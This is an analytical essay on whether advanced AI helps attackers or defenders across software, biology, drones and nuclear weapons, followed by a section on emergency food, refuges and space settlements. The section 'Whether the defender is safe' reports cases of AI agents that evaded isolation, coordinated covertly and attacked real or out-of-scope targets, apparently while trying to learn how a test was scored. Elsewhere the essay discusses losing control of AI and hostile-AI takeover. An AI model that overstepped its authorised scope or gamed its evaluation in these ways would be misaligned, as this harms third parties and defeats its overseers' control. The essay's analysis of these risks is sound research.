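In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it would reduce many risks at once. His main example was molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects to atomic precision. Somebody might use it to make a tiny machine that copied itself and destroyed the living world, and such a machine might be much easier to build than a defence against it. Superintelligence could advise governments, and it would greatly speed up research, shortening the time between the danger and the defence. It had dangers of its own, but Bostrom thought people would have to face them eventually. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he generally preferred superintelligence to come first.

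Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent chance without superintelligence but only 5 per cent with its help. People then have a 72 per cent chance of surviving both if nanotechnology comes first, and an 85.5 per cent chance if superintelligence does.

The advantage can disappear if rushing superintelligence makes it more dangerous. If an early version has a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, and a later one, after more safety research, has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of surviving both technologies is 76 per cent in either order. The need to face a danger eventually is therefore a weak reason to face it soon.

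Nielsen also objects that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose a weapon is 10 years away and the defence against it is 16 years away. Speeding up both equally would shorten the 6-year gap between them. But if AI makes the weapon arrive five times as fast and the defence only twice as fast, the weapon arrives in 2 years and the defence in 8, so the gap is still 6 years and starts 8 years earlier. Even so, Nielsen has gradually come to think it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop protective technologies, which he finds unsettling.

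Bostrom, who pictured invention as drawing balls from an urn, later told a TED conference that there might be "golden balls" that would help protect people against the black ones, according to Brown's *How to Protect Humanity From the Invention That Inadvertently Kills Us All*. He did not know in which order the balls would come out, and in Brown's account he did not say that AI was a golden ball. If an urn held one golden ball and three black ones, people drawing at random would have only a one in four chance of finding the golden ball first.

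MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse are more cautious. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that the total thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. They expect this progress to include new weapons, and the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years. The same progress could also protect people, but only if somebody chooses to develop and deploy protective technologies early.

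They also reject the idea that people need only build a superintelligence that reliably does what they want and leave every other problem to it. Some dangers will arrive before it does. Some solutions, such as new institutions and treaties, take years to put in place, and even a brilliant adviser may be unable to hurry the governments that have to agree to them.

### Inventing, operating and advising

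The claim that AI will protect people combines several claims that need different evidence. People might use AI to invent defences, such as a new drug. They might have it run defences, such as watching a computer network and cutting off intruders. Or governments might use it to make better decisions and agreements, so that fewer people use dangerous technologies.

A defence designed by AI protects nobody until people build and distribute it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. If a vaccine takes 300 days from design to delivery, and design takes 30 of them, an AI that designs it instantly still leaves 270 days of testing, manufacture and delivery.

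An AI system must be more reliable to operate a defence than to carry out attacks. If a defender lets a system that gets each action right 99 per cent of the time make 100 changes to a hospital's computers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one goes wrong. An attacker whose system succeeds only 1 per cent of the time has the same 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. AI systems may therefore become useful for attack well before they are reliable enough for defence, at least where attackers lose little when an attempt fails.

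Unlike surveillance of individuals, better decisions could prevent attacks by governments. They would do less to stop a lone attacker, although a well-advised government might prepare for such an attack sooner.

### Software

Software is the best place to test whether AI favours defenders, because programs are already digital and developers can quickly check whether an attack or a repair works. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. He then considered how AI might affect each one, along with 48 other claims about conflict between computer networks. He concluded that the subject was too varied for a single answer.

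#### How defenders could win

At any moment, a program contains a finite number of flaws. Defenders gain most by fixing all of them, as in the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, but a tool that finds only some can also help a great deal. Suppose an AI tool can find 90 of a program's 100 flaws. If the developers fix those 90 before releasing the program, an attacker with an identical tool finds none of the remaining ten. An attacker with a better tool may find some of them, and new code can add more flaws, so the developers have to keep checking with the best tools available.

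Software fixes are also much easier to distribute than physical defences. Once a developer has written a fix, copying it to a million computers costs almost nothing. Respirators have to be manufactured and delivered, and each one protects only one person.

Developers can prove that a program lacks certain kinds of error. In formal verification, they state exactly what the program should do and then construct a mathematical proof that the code does it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed the main proof in 2009. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At that ratio, few organisations could afford to verify much of their software, but AI might write most of the proofs. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small, separate program can check every step.

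A cheaper method is to write programs in languages that prevent common mistakes. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70 per cent of the serious security flaws in some of their main products to errors in handling memory. Languages such as Rust rule out most of these errors if programmers use them as intended. Companies have been slow to rewrite old code because the work is expensive and dull, but Lohn thinks AI might need only modest improvements to do it on a large scale.

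Neither method makes a computer system completely secure. A proof covers only what people thought to specify, and it usually assumes that the hardware works correctly. It also cannot stop an employee from giving a password to an impostor.

Lohn expects small organisations to gain the most from such help. Large technology companies already employ skilled security teams, but a local water company may have no security specialist. The American government's guidance on securing information systems runs to almost 500 pages. Much of it isn't difficult to follow but takes a lot of work, some of which AI could do.

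#### Repairs that nobody installs

According to Lohn, installing a repair for a software flaw usually takes much longer than writing it. Suppose developers need 30 days to write a repair and their customers need another 200 days to install it. If AI writes the repair in one day, the total falls from 230 days to 201, about 13 per cent less. If AI instead halves the installation time, the total falls to 130 days.

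Customers often have good reasons to delay software repairs. A repair may require them to restart machines that other people are using, and a faulty one can cause a widespread outage. Frequent changes to one program can also break others that depend on it. Lohn therefore thinks AI could help more by testing repairs than by writing them faster.

Publishing a security patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. AI may make that comparison faster. Users who install the patch at once are safer, but those who wait may be in more danger than before its release.

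*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI gives attackers the advantage against critical infrastructure because operators are slow to repair it. Power and water systems sometimes run for years or decades with known flaws. Some cannot stop for maintenance, and others use software whose developer has gone out of business. An attacker needs just one flaw that the defenders have overlooked. The paper makes an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome web browser.

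Lohn's list contains the best answer to the claim that an attacker needs only one flaw. A well-designed network has several layers of defence, and its owners can monitor activity inside it, so an intruder who gets past the first layer may still fail. One flaw may also give access to only one organisation. To come near the threshold for devastating civilisation, an attack would have to disable essential services in many places at once and keep them disabled. Defenders could make this much harder even without fixing every machine.

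Attacks could still spread widely through software that many organisations share. Lohn warns that AI might increase this sharing. If a few AI systems write most of the world's code, the same mistake could appear almost everywhere, and a weakness in a popular AI defence system could expose all its customers at once. Developers could reduce this risk by instructing the AI systems to vary their methods.

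AI also gives defenders more to protect, because it produces more code and companies are adding AI components that attackers can manipulate. If companies replace manual controls with AI, their staff may lose the ability to run the equipment by hand. For example, a power station that survives a computer failure today because an engineer can turn a valve might not survive one in 20 years.

#### The evidence so far

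The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that criminals and groups associated with governments already use AI in cyberattacks. Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more remains uncertain, the report concludes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in a year. The institute measured task length on a scale developed by the research organisation METR. If the trend continued, an organisation that took a year to install a software fix would face attackers with much better tools than those available when developers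 wrote the fix.

Companies can give defenders time by restricting who may use a new model. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers full access to its GPT-6 Astra model. Early access helps most if the group includes people who maintain widely used software. They can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool, but this protects only customers who install the fixes before attackers catch up.

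### Biology

The advantages of software defence mostly disappear in biology. Nobody can install a repair in the human immune system by copying a file.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that an intelligence cut off from the outside world cannot harm anyone, however clever it is. The danger comes from what it can control, such as weapons or laboratories. People already control these, so a hostile superintelligence would only add one more to the number of those who could end civilisation. In one of his examples, 3,000 biologists could each end civilisation, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year. The median survival time for civilisation is then 231 years, and adding a superintelligence with the same chance of attacking would shorten it by 28 days.

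Sotos is more worried about what he calls savants, programs that far outperform people in only one or a few areas. A superintelligence would have to excel at nearly everything, including biotechnology, so software that excels at biotechnology must come no later than a superintelligence. If such software helps attackers, they will have it before anyone has a superintelligent protector.

He accepts that savants could help defenders too, but expects defence to come later and be weaker. His reasons are that a pandemic moves fast, the attacker chooses the pathogen, repairing a living body takes deeper knowledge than damaging it, and a remedy, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. Medical researchers are also learning to get past the immune system, for example to stop it from destroying the viruses used in gene therapy.

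Hendrycks and colleagues also expect cures to lag behind new pathogens. They point out that many existing viruses still have no cure, although scientists have studied some of them for decades.

These arguments are strong against the hope that AI will design a remedy after each attack, but weaker against defences that work without identifying the pathogen, such as filters and respirators. AI could help engineers make these cheaper or more comfortable, and factories could produce them before an attack. It could also improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These uses of AI require only specialised software, so defenders would not have to wait for superintelligence.

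Sotos's model can be used to estimate how effective such measures would have to be. If AI raised the number of people able to end civilisation from 3,000 to 30,000, the median survival time would fall from 231 years to about 23. Defences that stopped 90% of attacks would bring it back to 231 years, and defences that stopped 99% would raise it to about 2,300. At the 99% rate, AI would make civilisation safer than before, even though it had also helped attackers. Whether anyone can achieve such rates depends as much on barriers and their deployment as on AI.

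Sotos also notes that a hostile superintelligence could not instantly obtain billions of doses of a vaccine-resistant virus, however good its plan, nor could a friendly one instantly obtain billions of respirators. He wants people to use the time before a superintelligence exists to make laboratories, weapons and infrastructure harder to misuse. He calls rushing to create a benevolent superintelligence to protect humanity "the pinnacle of hubris" and compares it to building a god.

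### Drones and nuclear weapons

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI could make large swarms of small armed drones practical. They think it is currently much cheaper to build and operate a swarm than to protect people from one. They calculate that enough insect-sized drones to kill everyone on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. However, they allow each drone a space of 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres and miscalculate its volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. With the correct volume, eight billion drones, one per person, would only just fit, but secret production would still be a serious danger.

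An attacker with a large stock of very small drones would still struggle to reach everyone. Such drones carry little energy, so somebody would have to transport them close to their targets, and walls and closed windows would stop many of them. AI could also guide defensive drones, which Garfinkel and Dafoe thought might eventually fill the space around a target densely enough to protect it. But defenders would have to cover many places, and an attacker could choose the least protected.

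AI might help an interceptor distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy, but it might also help the attacker design better decoys. Faster industrial growth would also help both sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a much larger economy could support much larger nuclear arsenals.

An AI breakthrough that favoured the defender could also be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues consider one AI system that locates missile submarines and mobile launchers, and another that makes a missile shield work. Either could remove an enemy's ability to retaliate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a leading military power that expected others to acquire an effective shield might feel pressure to attack before they did.

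| Field | How AI might help attackers | How AI might help defenders | What holds the defenders back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds flaws | Finds the same flaws and writes repairs | Old systems and slow installation |
| Biology | Gives more people expert skills | Speeds up the design of remedies and barriers | Trials, manufacture and delivery |
| Drones | Guides large, cheap swarms | Guides interceptors | The number of places to protect |
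| Nuclear weapons | Finds submarines and launchers | Helps tell warheads from decoys | Countermeasures and rivals' fear of a first strike |

Because of differences like these, Hendrycks and colleagues want people to share a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but to restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. This rule is sensible for a specialised tool but harder to apply to a general AI model, which may help one person repair a web browser and another design a pathogen. A company can train a model to refuse some requests, but if it publishes the model's files, other people may be able to remove the restriction.

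### Advice and agreements

AI could also help governments agree to limit a weapon, so that they don't need a physical defence against it. Two rivals may both want a limit but fail to agree because neither wants to reveal what it would concede. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each could give an AI delegate access to its secrets. The delegates would negotiate, report the agreed terms, and erase their memory of everything else. AI might also help inspectors check that both sides comply, without the inspectors seeing unrelated secrets.

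An agreement negotiated by AI delegates would influence the decision to build or use a weapon, so it could work against many threats, including some that no shield can stop. But each government would have to believe that its delegate was loyal and that the other side had kept no copy of the conversation. Rivals who distrust each other's inspectors might distrust each other's software even more. An agreement between governments would also do little to stop a small group that had never signed it.

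Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will gain from a technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China competing to build superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, so both could gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share, and superintelligence cannot restore the earlier uncertainty.

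Fast technological change also leaves leaders less time to use good advice. If technology advanced ten times as fast while people stayed the same, the effect would be as if technology kept its normal pace and everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. An AI adviser could analyse the options in minutes, but the president would still need time to understand them and decide whether to trust the analysis.

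Leaders may ignore good advice or never ask for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials already choose advisers partly for their loyalty and ideology, and a politician might prefer an AI system that flatters them. Security and procurement rules can also stop civil servants from using the best models for sensitive work. Governments could change those rules and train staff now, so the advice is available in a crisis.

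AI can sometimes correct people's mistakes. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with the older model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. But the ability to change minds is just as useful for spreading false beliefs, and people who know this may stop listening to AI even when it is right.

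### Whether the defender is safe

An AI system that can find flaws in any program can help people repair the program or break into it. The AI system's owners therefore have to keep it away from attackers and be confident that it will stay within the limits they set. Several incidents in 2026 showed that developers could not yet rely on this.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) examines an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, and their developers had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored. An agent can therefore do real damage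 while pursuing a goal unrelated to causing harm.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, whose models broke into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. It completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). These figures show that a more capable model can be worse at keeping to its instructions. They do not measure how often the released model would behave this way, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to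 block hacking.

In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision was a sensible precaution, but a model that is too unsafe to release cannot protect anyone, and another developer may release one with similar abilities before the first developer has made its model safe.

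Nielsen points out that making one AI system safe does not make others safe. A few years after a large company builds a leading model, a small team can often build a better one. A protective AI would therefore have to keep ahead of every hostile system, or its owners would have to stop others from building one. Either approach would give the owners enormous power. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could use AI to seize control of a country or company before superintelligence exists. They add that a later superintelligence might then be unable to help, because the same people would control it.

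Other governments may also see a protective superintelligence as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's project that seems likely to produce overwhelming power or an AI that nobody can control. They think the threat of sabotage could deter such projects, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack. A government that wanted superintelligence only for defence would have the same difficulty as the builder of a missile shield, because its rivals could not be sure of its intentions.

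Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in governments racing to build superintelligence might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control. That is more than 30,000 times the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first nuclear test, which was a three in a million chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

The danger of using AI for defence depends on the task. Engineers can test a filter designed by AI, and a small program can check a proof written by AI, so neither requires much trust in the AI. But an AI agent that protects a power grid needs access to the grid, and nobody can check all of its decisions in advance. Its owners could require an engineer to approve each decision, but an attack run by AI might succeed before the engineer approved a response.

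## Shelters, emergency food and settlements in space

Emergency food, shelters and settlements on other planets could help enough people to survive an attack and its aftermath, without stopping the attack or keeping it away from most people. None of these technologies needs anything like the power of a nuclear weapon.

The number of survivors needed depends on the aim. Saving lives means reducing deaths. Saving civilisation means that the survivors can keep or rebuild industry, medicine and government. Saving the species requires only a group that lives long enough to raise children, generation after generation.

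A technology can achieve one of these aims and do little for the others. In a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, a shelter that kept 1,000 alive would save one person in eight million and prevent extinction. Emergency food that cut the deaths in a war from five billion to two billion would save three billion lives, but the species would probably have survived without the food, and the remaining deaths would still exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

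### How burning cities could cause a famine

Nuclear explosions over cities would start fires, and some of these could merge into firestorms, whose strong rising air could carry soot into the stratosphere. Rain usually washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reached the stratosphere, above the rain, could stay for years. Sunlight would warm the soot and lift it higher, while the ground below became darker, colder and drier. Crops would grow slowly, and in many places they would not ripen.

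Climate, crop and fisheries scientists published the main study of the resulting famine in 2022. They simulated the climate after six possible wars and used the results in models of food production. Three of the six show the range:

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
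| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two are wars between India and Pakistan, and the third involves the United States, Russia and several other countries. In the smallest war, calories from major crops fall by 7 per cent over the first five years. In the largest, they fall by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

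The famine figures depend on how people use and share food. The researchers assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat all the stored food in the first year. They left out substitute foods and hardier crops, which could reduce the deaths, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could increase them. They found that even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, households wasted none and farmers fed no edible crops to animals.

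Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the smallest war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer within 10 to 15 years. That is far fewer than the famine would cause, but the study did not measure ultraviolet damage to crops, which could matter much more.

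#### The dispute over soot

Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put that much there. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, lists several things researchers know little about: how much fuel modern cities contain, how fire spreads through rubble, how high the smoke would rise, and how much of it rain would remove on the way up.

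The size of the war is also uncertain. The National Academies suggest 2,000 warheads as a baseline for a large war between major powers, and think countries are more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes instead of 150 million. The amount would be smaller still if many warheads hit missile silos rather than cities.

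Large forest fires provide some evidence that soot can rise far enough. Sunlight lifted smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the study, and forests burn differently from cities.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgement. Even if he is right, that does not show how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

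### Feeding people without normal harvests

The quickest source of extra food is the crops that people now feed to animals or turn into fuel. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reports that using all crops for human food would increase the available calories by about 70 per cent, enough for some four billion more people. Farmers could also move hardy crops such as potatoes and sugar beet to the tropics, where fields would often stay free of frost. Factories could make sugar from wood, or grow edible bacteria on natural gas.

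Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, modelled these measures after a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. Most of them work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes research on such foods. They calculated the share of the world's minimum food needs, 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, that could be met in the worst month:

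| Measures | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and less food for animals and fuel | 29% | 52% |
| The same, with rationing and priority for people | 51% | 69% |
| The same, with substitute foods and relocated crops | 68% | 109% |

Without trade or any of these measures, the figure is 15 per cent. Starting from 51 per cent, trade and new foods each add 17 or 18 percentage points alone, but 58 together. Without trade, a country that can produce more food than it needs cannot feed people elsewhere.

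Feeding 68 per cent of today's eight billion people would still leave more than 2.5 billion without food. That is far fewer than the 6.8 billion in the model's worst case, but still more than twice the threshold for devastation. Emergency food could therefore save billions of lives and still fail to save civilisation, though it might save both if combined with trade.

The model probably overstates how many people would survive, because it leaves out deaths from the explosions, damage to power grids, economic collapse and further fighting. García Martínez and colleagues report that without machinery, irrigation, pesticides and synthetic fertiliser, yields of major crops would fall by 35 to 48 per cent even in normal weather. A nuclear war could both block sunlight and shut down the industry that supplies these inputs.

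#### How quickly the food could arrive

The world's food stocks would last only about six months. Rivers and colleagues assume that relocated crops take ten months to improve harvests, so until then people would have to live on rationed stocks, the crops that still grew, and animal feed. When their model excludes trade, Nigeria runs short of food in the first six months, so foods that arrive later prevent less starvation there.

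The plan calls for 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, about 150 times the area that existed in 2019. New seaweed farms would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times what factories made in 2016. Rivers and colleagues think that spending $30 million to $300 million on research and pilot plants beforehand would make the expansion feasible. This estimate excludes the cost of the greenhouses and factories themselves.

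*Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* is more sceptical about the value of a pilot study. It estimates a 53 per cent chance that the money would do less good than a gift to one of the top charities chosen by the evaluator GiveWell, and an 18 per cent chance that it would do at least ten times as much. The biggest uncertainties are how likely a nuclear winter is and whether governments would use what they learned from the pilot.

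Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, examined whether the United States could feed itself without trade in an even harder case, in which every crop in the world dies at once and none can grow again. With strict rationing, stored crops could last 21 to 22 months if the disaster struck in September, just before the main harvests, and almost 70 months if it struck in December.

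Growing all the replacement crops indoors would take almost seven times the country's current electricity supply. Growing bacteria that live on natural gas would take only about 6 per cent of the country's electricity and 16 per cent of its gas. Companies already use this process to make animal feed. The factories would cost about $530 billion. The bacteria do not provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements.

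Richards assumes that the disaster leaves factories and people unharmed. His result is therefore encouraging if a plant disease destroys harvests, but much less so if a country has just lost its cities. The cost would also be a serious obstacle for poor countries. At the same price per person, factories for the whole world would cost more than $12 trillion.

#### Whether countries would keep trading

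Governments often stop food exports during shortages. Several did so during the rice shortages of 2007 and 2008, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. All of these shocks were tiny compared with a nuclear winter. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) found that a severe loss of sunlight could cut food imports by 50 to 100 per cent in many countries.

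Preparation could make export bans less likely, because a government that expects to have enough food has less reason to keep it all. Rationing can also work well in a crisis. In Britain during the Second World War, it gave the poorest people better access to food than before the war. But Britain had a functioning government and allies that could send supplies.

### Refuges

A refuge would keep a small group alive so that its members could repopulate the world. The main proposals are stocked bunkers, isolated islands, and shelters with a crew always inside.

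Food for a small group is cheap. An adult can live on about 600 grams of dry grain a day, so 100 people would eat roughly 220 tonnes in ten years, which would fit in a modest warehouse. Ten years of grain for eight billion people would be about six times the world's annual cereal harvest. Storing that much is unrealistic, so bunkers can save the species but not most people. The occupants would also need water, clean air, power, medicine, seeds and tools.

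Nobody knows the smallest group that could repopulate the Earth. A common rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a population needs about 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to keep its genetic variety in the long term. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2008 that about 100 people might be enough, and that a refuge should include people who already live by hunting or subsistence farming. Rebuilding civilisation is much harder, because a hundred people could keep a library but could not run a steelworks, a hospital and a school while also growing their own food.

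A continuously crewed shelter can protect against a disease that spreads for months before anyone falls ill, whereas people who flee to an empty bunker may already be infected. Suppose a pathogen spreads unnoticed for four months, and two shelters each change their crew once a year, six months apart. At most one shelter will have admitted new people during those four months, so the other will still be safe. This works only if the crews never meet and nothing contaminated enters with their supplies.

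A shelter's occupants must eventually be able to leave or to produce their own food. A ten-year store of food would help them survive a ten-year nuclear winter, but it would only postpone their deaths if mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that might persist in soil, made the outside world permanently unsafe.

#### Islands and other isolated places

Islands can protect far more people than bunkers. According to García Martínez and colleagues, New Zealand, Australia and Uruguay might be able to feed their populations even with 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, while still feeding as many crops to animals as they do now. (Uruguay is not an island, but its climate would suffer less than most countries'.) Together they have about 35 million people, as well as universities, hospitals and working governments, so their survival would give civilisation a much better chance than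 a bunker would.

They would still have to adapt. A study found that New Zealand's current harvest of frost-resistant crops would not feed everyone there after a nuclear war, although a larger planting would. The country also imports fuel for its farm machinery, and might have to make some from rapeseed. Large numbers of hungry people could arrive from abroad.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that purpose-built refuges would make little difference in most catastrophes, partly because many people already live in remote places or work in submarines and bunkers. A new refuge saves the species only if the catastrophe is severe enough to kill everyone in those places, yet mild enough for people in the refuge to survive. If a particular catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, even a perfect refuge can remove only that 1 per cent.

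This is a good argument against expecting much from another bunker, but it is weaker for a pathogen that could reach every island. A submarine crew has food for months, not years, and an Antarctic station depends on deliveries. Peoples who avoid all contact with outsiders can feed themselves, but they might preserve the species and not modern knowledge. A crewed shelter that could produce its own food would add something these places lack.

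### Settlements in space

A settlement on Mars would be farther from a catastrophe on Earth than any island, but at first it would depend on Earth for spare parts, medicines and computer chips. If it had five years of essential parts and Earth never recovered, its people would die a few years after everyone else. To protect the species permanently, a settlement would have to make everything it needed to stay alive, including the machines that make other machines.

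Self-sufficiency would be much harder to achieve on Mars than on an island. People can survive on many islands with simple tools, but on Mars they would need advanced technology even to breathe. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that a settlement dependent on Earth could still help if it outlasted a temporary disaster, such as a nuclear winter, and its people then returned. A well-stocked shelter on Earth could do the same more cheaply.

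#### Thorstad's objection and Rendall's reply

Thorstad accepts that settlements would greatly reduce the danger from natural disasters, because asteroids or huge volcanic eruptions are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But natural disasters are a small part of the total danger on the estimates he considers. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) this century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000. Removing all the natural risk would reduce the total from about 16.67 per cent to 16.66 per cent.

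On these estimates, most of the danger comes from engineered diseases and hostile AI. Thorstad thinks that an AI able to take control of the Earth would probably also defeat a few colonists on Mars, and that people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to a nearby planet. Settlements around other stars might have years of warning, but he doesn't expect any to exist for many millennia.

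Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that some settlements would cut themselves off deliberately. People might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction. A computer virus or dangerous message cannot harm a settlement that refuses to receive it. An attacker could still send a spacecraft, but it would have to cross a great distance, and the settlers might see it coming. Only a few settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

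A critic in the same discussion objects that a hostile AI would not need anyone to receive a message, because it could send an automated weapon. The critic adds that the ten-year journey to Pluto would offer little protection, and that a settlement there would be easier to destroy than a city on Earth. Rendall thinks few attackers would have a motive to hunt down isolated settlers. The critic answers that an AI seeking every available resource would have the same motive to attack Pluto as Earth.

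The disagreement is therefore partly about which threats are likely. Distance protects well against a disease that spreads by accident, but much less well against an enemy that searches for survivors. It offers no protection from vacuum collapse, the most extreme possibility Ord mentions, in which a hypothetical change in the state of empty space would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached.

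#### How shared dangers undo the arithmetic

The usual case for many settlements is that the chance of losing all of them is much smaller than the chance of losing one. If five self-sufficient settlements each have a 10 per cent chance of destruction in a century, and their fates are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000.

Suppose that each settlement's total risk is still 10 per cent, but 2 percentage points of it come from a single cause that would destroy them all, such as a hostile AI. The chance of losing all five is then just over 2 per cent, about 2,000 times as high. Building five more settlements would make almost no difference, because the shared cause would destroy those too.

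In effect, Rendall argues that some settlements would escape the shared cause. If each of the five had an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping, the shared cause would have a 59 per cent chance of destroying them all if it struck, and the overall chance of it destroying everyone would be 1.2 per cent. With 50 settlements, that overall chance would fall to 0.01 per cent. Adding settlements would therefore help a great deal if their chances of escape were independent, but much less if they all relied on the same method of hiding and the enemy discovered it.

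### The five tests

| Test | Emergency food | Refuges | Space settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Replaces lost harvests | Keep a few people away from the harm | Keep people on another planet |
| Strength | Could save billions of lives, especially with trade | Could save the species; a large island might save civilisation | Could save the species, and perhaps civilisation, once self-sufficient |
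| Breadth | War, volcanoes, asteroids and crop diseases | Most threats that pass before supplies run out | Threats that stay on one planet |
| Timing | Months to years, or less with preparation | Islands already exist; crewed shelters would take years | Self-sufficiency is probably a distant prospect |
| Own danger | May make war seem survivable | May make leaders feel safe | Could bring new weapons and conflicts |

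Emergency food rates best on strength, and refuges rate best on breadth. Space settlements rate worst on timing, because they are unlikely to be self-sufficient before people face many of the dangers the settlements are meant to help them escape.

Settlements in space may also create new dangers. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and Thorstad reports that some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing it for this reason. People in each new settlement could also invent something that threatens all the others. If each settlement had a 0.1 per cent chance per century of creating a weapon that nobody could escape, the total risk per century would be about 1 per cent with ten settlements and 63 per cent with 1,000.

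#### Would people take more risks?

Preparations for surviving a nuclear war might make leaders more willing to fight one. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that nuclear winter gave a country a reason not to attack even an enemy that could not retaliate, because the smoke would ruin the attacker's own harvests. Later scientists called this "self-assured destruction", according to Ross. A government that could feed its people through a nuclear winter would have less reason to fear one.

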